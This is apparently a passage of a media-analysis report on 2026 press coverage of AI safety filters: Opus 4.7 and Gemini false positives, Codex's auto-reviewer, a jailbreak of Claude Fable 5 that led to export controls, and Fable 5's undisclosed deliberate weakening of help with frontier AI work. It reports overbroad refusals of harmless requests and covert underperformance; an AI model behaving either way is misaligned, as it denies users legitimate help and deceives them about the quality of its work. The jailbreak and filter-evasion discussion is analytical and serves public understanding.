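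A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to the two March changes and the instruction about short messages, none of which involves a safety filter. Anthropic also wrote that the API was unaffected. Cursor presumably reaches Claude through the API, so the blocks in Cursor must have had another cause.

The users were right that something was wrong. Anthropic had at first found their reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests had not reproduced the problems. It later thanked the people who posted "specific, reproducible examples online" for making the fixes possible. Users were less accurate about the cause, if Anthropic's explanation is right. Some suspicion of that explanation is reasonable, because lower effort saves computing power, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude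 Code’s monthlong decline*, quoted the company as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Complaints about filters probably deserve the same treatment, with more trust in reports that something stopped working than in theories about why.

Neither Anthropic's post nor Nolan's article on it mentions blocked requests, which is reasonable because both are about code quality. But a developer whose real problem was the filter could read that Anthropic had "resolved" all three issues as of April 20 and mistakenly think that included theirs.

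The post also contains the sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models", which is easy to misread. Anthropic had disclosed in the launch announcement a week earlier that it experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities during training. The two statements can both be true if "degrade" means making a model worse after its release. The spokesperson who answered Schirano in November relied on the same distinction. It isn't much comfort to a security researcher who finds the new model less helpful than the old one.

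### Policy or fault?

The Cursor threads give more detail than the news stories. In the main one, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a user building an assembly-line work scheduler reported that the filter had blocked the message "hello!". In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), another user listed blocks on changing a setting from true to false and on making a test fail instead of pass. The user who started *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations* had asked the model to repair more than 160 wrongly encoded files and was blocked after it had started. A user working on a web calculator decided that the blocking was "clearly a bug".

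Cursor's staff disagreed, replying that the message came directly from Anthropic's moderation, that the cybersecurity filters on Opus 4.7 were stricter than those on Opus 4.6, and that the filter scanned the whole chat and the codebase. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, they also reported seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". They suggested removing files that dealt with logins, encryption or networking from the material sent to the model.

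If so, the trigger for "hello!" could be anywhere in the earlier chat or the project's files. One user in the main thread was repeatedly blocked for replying "Go ahead." to plans that Opus 4.7 itself had proposed, in a project that analysed surveillance footage. Unusually, this user thought one of the blocks was right, because the project could look like an attempt to build bias into a system. The user got the work through by adding a paragraph that explained its purpose. People posting later in that thread point out that such explanations use up paid credits, even when the original request was legitimate.

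Some details suggest a software fault. The same simple prompt could pass once and fail later. One user noticed that the trouble came when the model tried to ask a question or open a file, and another's problems began after updating Cursor. The error data for several blocks includes "ERROR_OPENAI", which is odd for an Anthropic model but is probably a leftover label in Cursor's code. The intermittent failures are also weak evidence, because the conversation changes with every attempt, and so do the model's answers, which the filter may also check.

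*Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, a bug report from a version of Cursor dated mid-May, contains the best single clue to the cause of the error. Its error data includes the phrase "cyber_policy_review", which suggests that a safety classifier caused the error, not a crash. The user was already on the older Opus 4.6, so switching back to that model, as Cursor's staff had recommended, didn't always help.

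Cursor had an obvious interest in blaming Anthropic. One user suspected instead that Anthropic was blocking Cursor to push people towards its own tools. The GitHub complaints count against that theory because they concern Claude Code, one of Anthropic's own tools.

The classifier probably caused most of these blocks, but that doesn't mean Anthropic wanted them. It had announced a filter for high-risk cybersecurity requests, and a request to change a setting isn't one. Users could have narrowed down the cause by opening an empty project, sending "hello!" twenty times, then adding the real files one by one until the block appeared. The bug reports instead gave "use opus 4.7" and "Open any file in your project" as the instructions for reproducing the problem.

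There were also real service faults. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), engineers had identified a service problem by 08:43 UTC on April 25 and declared it over at 11:58. A developer whose request failed that morning may have run into this problem rather than the filter.

### The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex

In July, OpenAI had trouble with a safety check in Codex, its rival to Claude Code. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that users previously had to either approve such actions themselves, over and over, or give the agent full access. Auto-review has a second AI agent make the decision. Unlike the Opus 4.7 filter, which restricts what a user may ask for, it restricts what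 the AI may do on the user's behalf.

A reviewer that is too strict can stop work entirely. According to OpenAI's documentation, when the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the main agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews, so wrongly denying one action in five would be enough to end it.

On July 9, OpenAI shipped a version of Codex with new instructions for the reviewer, and on July 13 it restored the old ones. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes the release note, which calls the change "rolling back a prompting regression". A regression is a change that makes software worse. The rollback is stronger evidence of a real problem than 30 bug reports, because companies rarely undo their own work within four days without a reason. The note doesn't specify whether the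 reviewer blocked too much, blocked too little, or failed in some other way.

Vaughan's account, on a personal blog, is much more definite. Vaughan attributes a "catastrophic" rate of false positives to the new instructions and reports that the reviewer mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft. The footnote for the uploads leads to the July 9 release notes, which came out with the faulty version and so are unlikely to contain complaints about it. Two more examples, about publishing software packages and replacing old passwords, have no footnote.

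The blog post also presents the reversal as the climax of months of user complaints. Most of those complaints concern a different system, a classifier that checks the conversation for signs of hacking and then either passes the request to an older model or hides the answer. Of the six GitHub reports Vaughan describes, only one is dated between July 9 and July 13, and it is about hidden answers, so it concerns the classifier. These reports don't establish Vaughan's claim that the reviewer blocked harmless uploads, though it may well have done so.

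### The Gemini app

Anthropic had announced its stricter filter and OpenAI its reversal, but users of Google's Gemini app had to infer that anything had changed. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an article on a site devoted to criticism of AI, attributes the refusals to an app update from around August 26, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". After the update, users on Google's support forum described blocked fiction and role-play. One reported that the app had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

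The article's main number, taken from the app-market tracker MWM, is a fall in the app's Play Store rating from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because MWM recorded a fall of almost the same size, from 3.66 to 2.87, after an earlier Gemini update and blamed functional problems such as invented answers. Ratings of this app apparently drop by this much for more than one reason. The starting ratings are also a full star apart, so the two falls may not measure the same thing.

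Complaints about Gemini's quality came first, as they had with Claude. In early August, Shapiro (2026) reported in the newspaper Israel Hayom, in *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?*, that users were seeing endless loops of text, lost context and replies in the wrong language. Someone who gave the app one star at the end of the month could have been angry about any of these problems.

The AI Downside deserves credit for covering both kinds of error. It cites a user's 26 tests, in which the filters blocked harmless character descriptions but let explicit images through, and it notes that this was one person's work, not a formal audit. But it gives both August 9 and September 9 as the date of the tests. If they took place in August, they came more than two weeks before the update and can't show what it did. The September date is a day after the article was published.

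The article also treats the tests as convincing because they match what everyone else was describing, but that agreement is weaker evidence if the people who agree had been reading the same forums.

A large user base makes forum complaints hard to interpret. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) reported that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. If the filter wrongly stopped one user in a thousand, the million people affected could easily fill a support forum, and the forum might look much the same if the filter stopped one in ten.

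### What changes in the retelling

SC Media's summary of the Opus 4.7 story is careful by the standards of such rewrites. It uses "reportedly" once in the headline and twice in the first paragraph, and it adds "users say" to the claim that the classifier caused the surge. But the last paragraph gives Claude's refusal to process Russian prompts and its blocking of "legitimate" teaching material as examples without any such qualifier, although the evidence is still what users wrote on GitHub.

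SC Media's summary also makes some changes that are easier to miss. It describes the release of Opus 4.7 as "intended to enhance safety and prevent misuse", but Anthropic announced the model mainly as an improvement in software engineering, with filters to prevent misuse. SC Media's description makes the release look like a failed safety project rather than a product with an irritating filter. The summary also counts "reports of AUP violations", which sounds as if users had broken the acceptable use policy, when they were reporting that they hadn't.

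SC Media also attributes the problem to the updated classifier in Opus 4.7, but that explanation doesn't fit its own statement that complaints had been escalating since October.

The coverage omits Anthropic's launch-day announcement that it was trying out these filters before a wider release of stronger models. Without this fact, the filter just looks badly made. A reader who knows it will see the false alarms as a side effect of a deliberate trial, and may think better of the company for testing first or worse of it for testing on paying customers.

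SC Media also refers readers to The Register for "further coverage", although its whole item comes from The Register, which it credits at the bottom. Readers who miss the credit may think two outlets confirmed the story independently. Search results and AI-written digests can add to this effect, because each rewrite looks like another independent source.

Attribution can even disappear within a single page. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) covered developers' complaints for the technology site The Next Web in November. The page's browser-tab title begins "Developers say", but the title for sharing on social media omits those words. The social media title also refers to "copies", while the summary beneath it refers to "commissioned game work". Here the shorter wording favours the company, because refusing to copy somebody's game sounds sensible,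 whereas refusing a paid commission sounds like a fault.

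## Claude Fable 5 in the news: too strict, then too weak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Wednesday, users were complaining that it wouldn't answer harmless questions. By Friday night it was offline, because the US government had learned that researchers could get past its filters. Anthropic announced no change to its cybersecurity or biology filters in those four days, so reporters covered the same filters first as too strict and then as too weak.

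| Date in 2026 | What happened | Filters on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, to a small group | Deliberately broad |
| June 10–11 | Users and researchers complain about blocked questions | No announced change |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about a jailbreak | No announced change |
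| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users | Model offline |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Model offline |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Model offline |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Stricter on cybersecurity; Anthropic expects more false positives in coding |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows the biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing |

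### Blocked questions about cancer and code

Anthropic had warned in its launch post that the filters were "stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because it wanted to release Fable 5 soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

Most reporters quoted users' posts, but Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) also includes the reporter's own test. When the reporter asked Fable 5 how cancer misinformation spreads online and what the different types of cancer are, Claude switched to Opus 4.8. This confirmed what users had said. It also showed that the filter was working as Anthropic had announced, not malfunctioning, so the better question is whether Anthropic should have set it so broadly.

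The malfunction frame fits another complaint better. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, which The Register published on June 10, quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" and Claude had read no files. No policy on biology covers a greeting, so if his description is complete, either the classifier was wrong or something attached to his account triggered it. The Register didn't establish which. Another user reported a block while editing a résumé for a job in application security.

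Famulare called the switch "silent", while Anthropic said it informs users whenever a switch happens. Both descriptions may be fair. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so someone who read only the answer could miss it.

TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, said that a request for secure code counted as cybersecurity, and guessed that the filter reacts to keywords. TechCrunch printed his guess without checking it, although Anthropic had described its classifiers as AI systems.

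Suiche also defended the company, saying that at a release like this it is better to catch too many people than too few and relax the filter later. Readers are more likely to believe that from an annoyed customer like him than from Anthropic.

By Thursday, even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, had called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported. That week, the independent newsletter Understanding AI ran the headline *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, though much of the anger the article described was about limits on AI research that Anthropic had hidden from users.

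### The shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had meanwhile found a way past Fable 5's filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. The finding reached the White House partly by accident, according to *The week that changed AI*, Fortune's reconstruction of the episode (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

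The government acted only against Anthropic. On Friday at about 1 p.m., officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, a source at Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter imposing export controls followed at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the US or worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

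Coverage then shifted from safeguards that were too strict to safeguards that were too weak. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a nearly pure example of the failure frame. Later in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier published a two-sentence post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), which didn't mention how serious the jailbreak was or that Anthropic had already withdrawn the model. The earliest comments on the post date from June 23, eleven days after the suspension. One commenter asked what the jailbreak proved, since hardly any users could repeat it.

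The failure frame was never the only one in that week's coverage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "simply cartoonish". Kahn also quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Girnus wrote that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. Ma (2026), in *'It's not a jailbreak'*, put an expert's rejection of the government's case in the headline. Many of these stories used the control frame, this time with the government as the controlling power.

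But nearly everyone was now arguing about whether the filters had failed, and the complaint that they blocked too much almost vanished. Kahn and Ma don't mention it, and neither do Herrera and Nolan, FOX Business or Axios' story on the takedown. The complaint was available to reporters, because on the night of the shutdown Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that "many users have complained that they [its safeguards] are overly broad". The omission matters because a reader who knows that the filter already stops questions about cancer will think differently about a demand to tighten it.

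The complaints came from different people as the week went on, although the filters hadn't changed. In the first half of the week, technology and security reporters wrote up complaints from programmers and scientists. After the shutdown, reporters relied mainly on administration officials, most of them unnamed, and on people close to Anthropic. This change in sources probably explains most of the shift in coverage, although these are some twenty articles and not a random sample.

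### The government's reasons

The government did not publish its order, the reason for it or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out at the time. The public knows about the order only through a letter that journalists saw, posts on X and mostly anonymous officials.

The letter is the best evidence. Reuters obtained a copy, and its *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. When he lifted the controls on June 30, Lutnick again wrote of "diversion risks", the danger that a technology reaches people who shouldn't have it. A jailbreak could be one way for that to happen, but the concern is broader than whether a filter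 works.

Officials gave other reasons in private. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company had claimed to jailbreak "Mythos", and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. The name is confusing because Amazon's report concerned Fable 5, and Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity filter to get past. An official also told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. If so, that would explain why the government left Anthropic's rivals alone.

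According to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, Anthropic's behaviour was a further reason for the export controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a Semafor story (Albergotti, 2026), reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Sacks wrote that the administration then acted reluctantly, and officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take the model down. Nobody has published a record of the calls.

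Semafor's main claim, based on one unnamed person, was that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

Herrera and Nolan add history that makes the jailbreak look less decisive. They cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. On this account, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. The filter's failure doesn't fully explain why the government stepped in, but the public record doesn't show how much each reason counted.

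### Minor and universal jailbreaks

Much of the dispute came from the word "jailbreak", which covers anything from a trivial slip to a complete defeat of the filters. Anthropic set out three grades of jailbreak on June 30. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter would have blocked mainly as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such help, so an attacker can reuse the same method across many tasks.

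Anthropic graded Amazon's finding as minor. Fable 5 had identified a number of software flaws for the researchers and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models that it asked to write the demonstration code succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

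Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she describes what the researchers obtained as the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. She is the only outsider these stories name as having read the report, and Anthropic gave it to her. She has real expertise, having once advised on an international agreement about exporting this kind of technology, but readers should still know how she got the report, which CyberScoop, Ma and Axios all disclosed.

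FOX Business reported a far worse problem, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. It gave no evidence for this. Axios had reported only that at least five other companies called officials, which they could have done without finding anything themselves. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak.

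Anthropic's comparison is also incomplete. It shows that weaker models can match what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but it doesn't show how much a determined attacker could have got by using the same technique on a harder task. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and outsiders can't check that without both the report and the model.

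One omission favours the company by making its model sound harder to jailbreak. The launch post reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but added that the UK's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* and CyberScoop both reported the bug bounty result and left out the institute's progress. Anthropic's own statement on June 12 did the same, though it listed the institute among its testers.

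Anthropic has since begun to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily people can find the technique. No such scale existed on June 12, so officials and Anthropic could agree that there was a jailbreak but disagree completely about whether it mattered. Some general readers learned part of the distinction early, because Kahn reported on June 13 that Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and not universal. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman mentioned all three grades in their Reuters report on the end of the controls.

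### Can a filter be too strict and too weak?

Anthropic's June 12 statement presented the complaints about broad filters as a sign of how strong the filters were, but a filter can block too many harmless messages and still miss too many attacks. For example, a filter that blocked half of all messages at random would draw many complaints and still let half of the attacks through.

Persistence makes the combination more likely. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of getting through at least once in *n* attempts is then

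1 − 0.99^*n*

which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Someone with a question about cancer tries once or twice and gives up, while an attacker keeps going. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can notice a user who fails ninety times and ban them. Anthropic gave this as one reason for keeping records of Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. Still, the people who give up first will tend to be the harmless ones.

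By Moussouris's account of Amazon's finding, Fable 5 refused the researchers' request at first and they got results only later. People who agree on what the filter did can still disagree about which response was the mistake, because that depends on whether the request was dangerous. Moussouris considered it ordinary defensive work, which would make the refusal a false positive and the later answer correct. The government considered it dangerous, which would make the refusal correct and the later answer a false negative.

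So both complaints can be true of the filter as a whole, though not of that one request. The evidence is stronger for "too strict", which a reporter's test, several named researchers and Anthropic's own admissions all support. For "too weak", the public evidence shows that people got past the filter, but not that they obtained dangerous help they couldn't have found elsewhere. That may be partly because the government has not published its evidence. It ran its own tests, according to an official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

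More than 80 security executives and experts combined both complaints in an open letter to the government in mid-June. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that Fable 5's oversensitive guardrails had been "a source of humor" among security workers on launch day. They also argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They concluded that the government should lift the controls. Many of them had an interest in that outcome because they wanted to use the model.

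### The stricter filter in July

Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Accounts of how it passed government review differ. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". An official told Axios that the centre and the NSA had judged the company's changes not good enough, which led to further fixes. Both accounts may be right, since a very strong filter can still miss the specific problem a reviewer is most concerned about. Neither account quotes the centre.

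FOX Business deserves credit for reporting the new classifier's downside for users. Its June story had not mentioned false positives, but its later article, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, quoted Anthropic's warning about coding and debugging. Reuters reported that blocked requests would frustrate users but did not say which requests. Axios' long reconstruction of the negotiations omitted the downside for users. On July 2, Harvey (2026) noted "mixed reactions from developers" in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*.

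None of the three reports on the settlement pointed out that the new classifier sends the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, users can still get what the government objected to, unless Opus 4.8's own filters stop it. The fix could still be useful against harder tasks, where Fable 5 is better. But on Anthropic's own evidence, programmers were putting up with a change that removed little danger in the case that prompted it.

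### Eight articles compared

*Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026), on the website Boing Boing, was the harshest headline of launch day. The table shows whether that story and seven others included each of six facts or views that help readers judge a restriction.

| Article | Reason for the filters | Rate of blocking | Fallback | Route for professionals | Independent view | Company's side |
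|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, June 9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with no clear date | No | Yes, interview |
| Toohey, Boing Boing, June 9 | No | Yes, under 5% of sessions | Yes | In part: mentions Mythos 5 | No | Quotes from launch post |
| Help Net Security, June | Yes | Yes, under 5% of sessions | Yes | In part: mentions Mythos 5 | Yes, but on the release and not the filters | Quotes from launch post |
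| The Register, June 10 | In part | Yes, under 5% of sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, added later |
| Franceschi-Bicchierai, TechCrunch, June 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No immediate reply |
| Business Insider, June | Yes | Yes, over 95% of sessions unaffected | Yes | Yes, planned for biology | Yes | Yes, statement |
| CyberScoop, mid-June | Yes | No | Yes | In part: mentions restricted access to Mythos | Yes | In part: cites its testing |
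| FOX Business, mid-June | In part | No | No | No | In part: unnamed, on the politics | Yes, statement and source |

Boing Boing's story is much better than its headline. The text explains that the filter passes the question to an older model, whereas a kill switch would stop the machine. In a one-minute read, Toohey also reports that the filters affect under 5% of sessions and that Anthropic admits they catch harmless requests. He lists the topics that trigger them but doesn't mention the reason, which is the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the filter looks like plain hostility to customers.

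TechCrunch did the opposite. It explained the danger and mentioned the programme through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions, but it left out the rate. The rate would have shown how common the problem was across all users, though not among the security researchers in the story, whose work triggers the filter far more often.

Business Insider's article is the only one that fully covers all six columns and the only one whose reporter tested the model. Its outside expert, David Kasten of Palisade Research, considered the filters a good-faith effort but expected people to get around them eventually. He said this before the shutdown made such workarounds the main story. He also argued that if the public keeps getting answers from the older model, people may underestimate how capable the new one is, a drawback the other articles don't mention.

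The Register asked Anthropic how many requests the model refused and reported that it got no immediate answer. It also pointed out that the true false-positive rate could be above or below 5%. The article discloses that the most quotable critic it cites runs a service that helps people remove guardrails from models.

Axios gave a useful warning on launch day, not shown in the table, that the filters might reroute some legitimate scientific and security work. Most users hadn't run into the filters yet. But everything Axios said about how well they worked came from Anthropic.

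Only CyberScoop covered both complaints. It also stated, without attribution, that outside research had "not found ways to bypass" the model's safeguards around hacking. That claim is too strong, because two weeks later Anthropic itself described Amazon's finding as a minor bypass.

FOX Business does worst in the table, partly because the table suits stories about filters and the FOX story was about a quarrel with the government. Even so, the story omits that the model sends blocked questions to an older model, a fact that was public and bears directly on whether Anthropic had been reckless.

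A yes in the table can stand for a single clause or several paragraphs, and eight articles are far too few to rank the outlets. The table also doesn't show whether the figures in the articles are right. The Register cited an estimate of 18 to 30 million users, while Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Three Fortune stories repeated Anthropic's phrase without comparing it with any other estimate. Anthropic may have meant people who had access to the model, and The Register may have meant people who used Claude, but the gap is large enough that reporters should have asked about it.

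### Did anyone report the August change?

Anthropic reported the 85% cut in biology fallbacks on August 7. It expected people who want to understand symptoms, interpret lab results or study biology to face far fewer interruptions, and doctors to get more help with clinical tasks. Business Insider's questions about cancer would probably go through now.

Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an older model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A headline such as "Anthropic fixes its biology filter" would have misled the immunologists and disease modellers who complained in June.

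In the August announcement, Anthropic also described the launch restrictions more bluntly than it had at the time. At launch, it had written that "most" biology and chemistry requests would fall back. In August, it wrote that it had intentionally launched with "almost all biology queries blocked". A follow-up story could have reported the difference.

Searches turned up no report of the August change by Business Insider, The Register, TechCrunch or Boing Boing. This is weak evidence that they ignored it, because search engines miss articles, paywalls hide them, and a reporter may have mentioned the update briefly in another story or a newsletter. To be sure, someone would have to check each outlet's archive from August 7 onwards.

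Even if the outlets never reported that the filter had improved, that wouldn't prove bias against Anthropic. They may have passed over the company's report because it wasn't funny or surprising, as a filter that blocks "hello" is. They may also skip most product updates, including ones that make a company look bad. A researcher would need to compare many cases from several companies to show that the outlets treat complaints and fixes differently.

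Some later changes got coverage, such as the looser cybersecurity filters that Axios reported in September. But Axios hadn't led with the complaints in June, so its readers needed the correction less than readers of outlets that had.

Whatever anyone's motives, someone who read only the June complaints would have been too optimistic about coding in July, when the filter got stricter, and too pessimistic about everyday medical questions after August 7. An outlet can easily fix this by adding a dated line to the old article. The Register already updated its "hello" story once, on the day it came out, to add Anthropic's reply.

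## Reporting on the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed the subjects that its new filters covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic promised in the post to tell users whenever one of these filters sent a request to an older model. The post did not mention a fourth subject, building advanced AI. On page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a technical document covering its abilities, tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with this work and that users would not see this happen.

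Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the launch on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy late the next evening. Critical attention exposed a real problem and led Anthropic to change its policy, although some reporting got basic facts wrong.

### The paragraph on page 13

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original wording on his blog. The limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were software for a model's first and largest stage of training, systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

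Fable 5 would keep answering such requests itself, but less well. Anthropic named three methods it might use: changing the prompt that reaches the model, adjusting the model's internal activations with "steering vectors", and retraining a small part of the model. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic defended the limits on safety grounds, saying it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban mainly restrains people who choose to follow it.

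### From the system card to Wired

On launch day, someone posted the card to the technology forum Hacker News, and a reader quoted the paragraph 52 minutes later in the thread, Hacker News' *System Card*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, published a long criticism the same day, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Another blogger, Jonathon Ready, wrote a post called "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know", which Willison shared with his readers.

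Press coverage followed on Wednesday, June 10. Goldman (2026) gathered the reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Maxwell Zeff of Wired broke the news that Anthropic was changing course, which Willison called a "big scoop". Goldman's article is timestamped 1:43 p.m., but it includes the reversal, which Understanding AI dates to late that evening. Fortune presumably updated the article, so afternoon readers may have seen a rather different story.

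When someone complains about a blocked request, such as a blocked "hello", readers usually depend on the user's description of what happened. Reports on the hidden limits relied instead on the company's own written statement, which anybody could look up. But none of these accounts includes a weakened answer that somebody had caught, so people were reacting to the policy rather than to damage they had measured.

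People learned of the restriction from Fable 5's documentation, where Anthropic had written that the model would not switch to another. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported instead that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction, and that researchers had noticed Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. Engadget's version credits the critics with evidence they didn't have, and it makes Anthropic look worse, because a limit that outsiders discover by testing suggests a cover-up.

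It isn't clear how much the press contributed to the reversal. The outcry on X came before the news stories, but Anthropic announced its decision partly through statements to Wired and Fortune. Reporters' questions may at least have forced the company to answer sooner.

### Why Anthropic hid the limits

An Anthropic spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company's developer account on X gave a fuller explanation, which Willison also reproduced. According to the account, a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time, whereas a hidden filter can be narrower and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

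The reasoning for hiding the limits is that a notice would help people get around them. Someone who wanted help with a banned task could reword the request until the notice stopped appearing, and would then know they had got past the filter. To prevent this, the company would have to block a wide margin of requests around the banned task. Without a notice, the person can't tell which wording worked, so the company can target only the banned task.

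*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an existing method of this kind from the UK's AI Security Institute, which evolves prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. A slightly worse answer gives such a method much less information. The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use hidden limits against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more urgent, if such limits resist jailbreaks better. Anthropic's explanation doesn't answer that. It also doesn't explain why the launch post didn't mention the limits, since telling the public that they exist doesn't reveal whether a particular prompt triggered them.

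After the change, Claude Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests, and users saw a notice each time. Anthropic warned that there would be more false positives while it improved the classifiers. A commenter on the LessWrong essay soon reported a possible false positive, in which Claude switched to Opus 4.8 during an attempt to check and fix doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Users had little time to judge the change, because the government's export controls took Fable 5 offline that Friday.

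### The control frame

Most people who complained about Fable 5's filters that week treated them as a faulty product. Lambert's essay is a nearly complete example of the control frame, in which the problem is that one company decides who may do what.

Lambert's criticism performs all four of Entman's framing functions. He defines the problem as Anthropic misleading its users about the help they are getting. He attributes this to leaders who have a narrow view of AI and a lead over rivals to protect. He judges that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI". As a remedy, he proposes a strong supply of open models that people can inspect and change.

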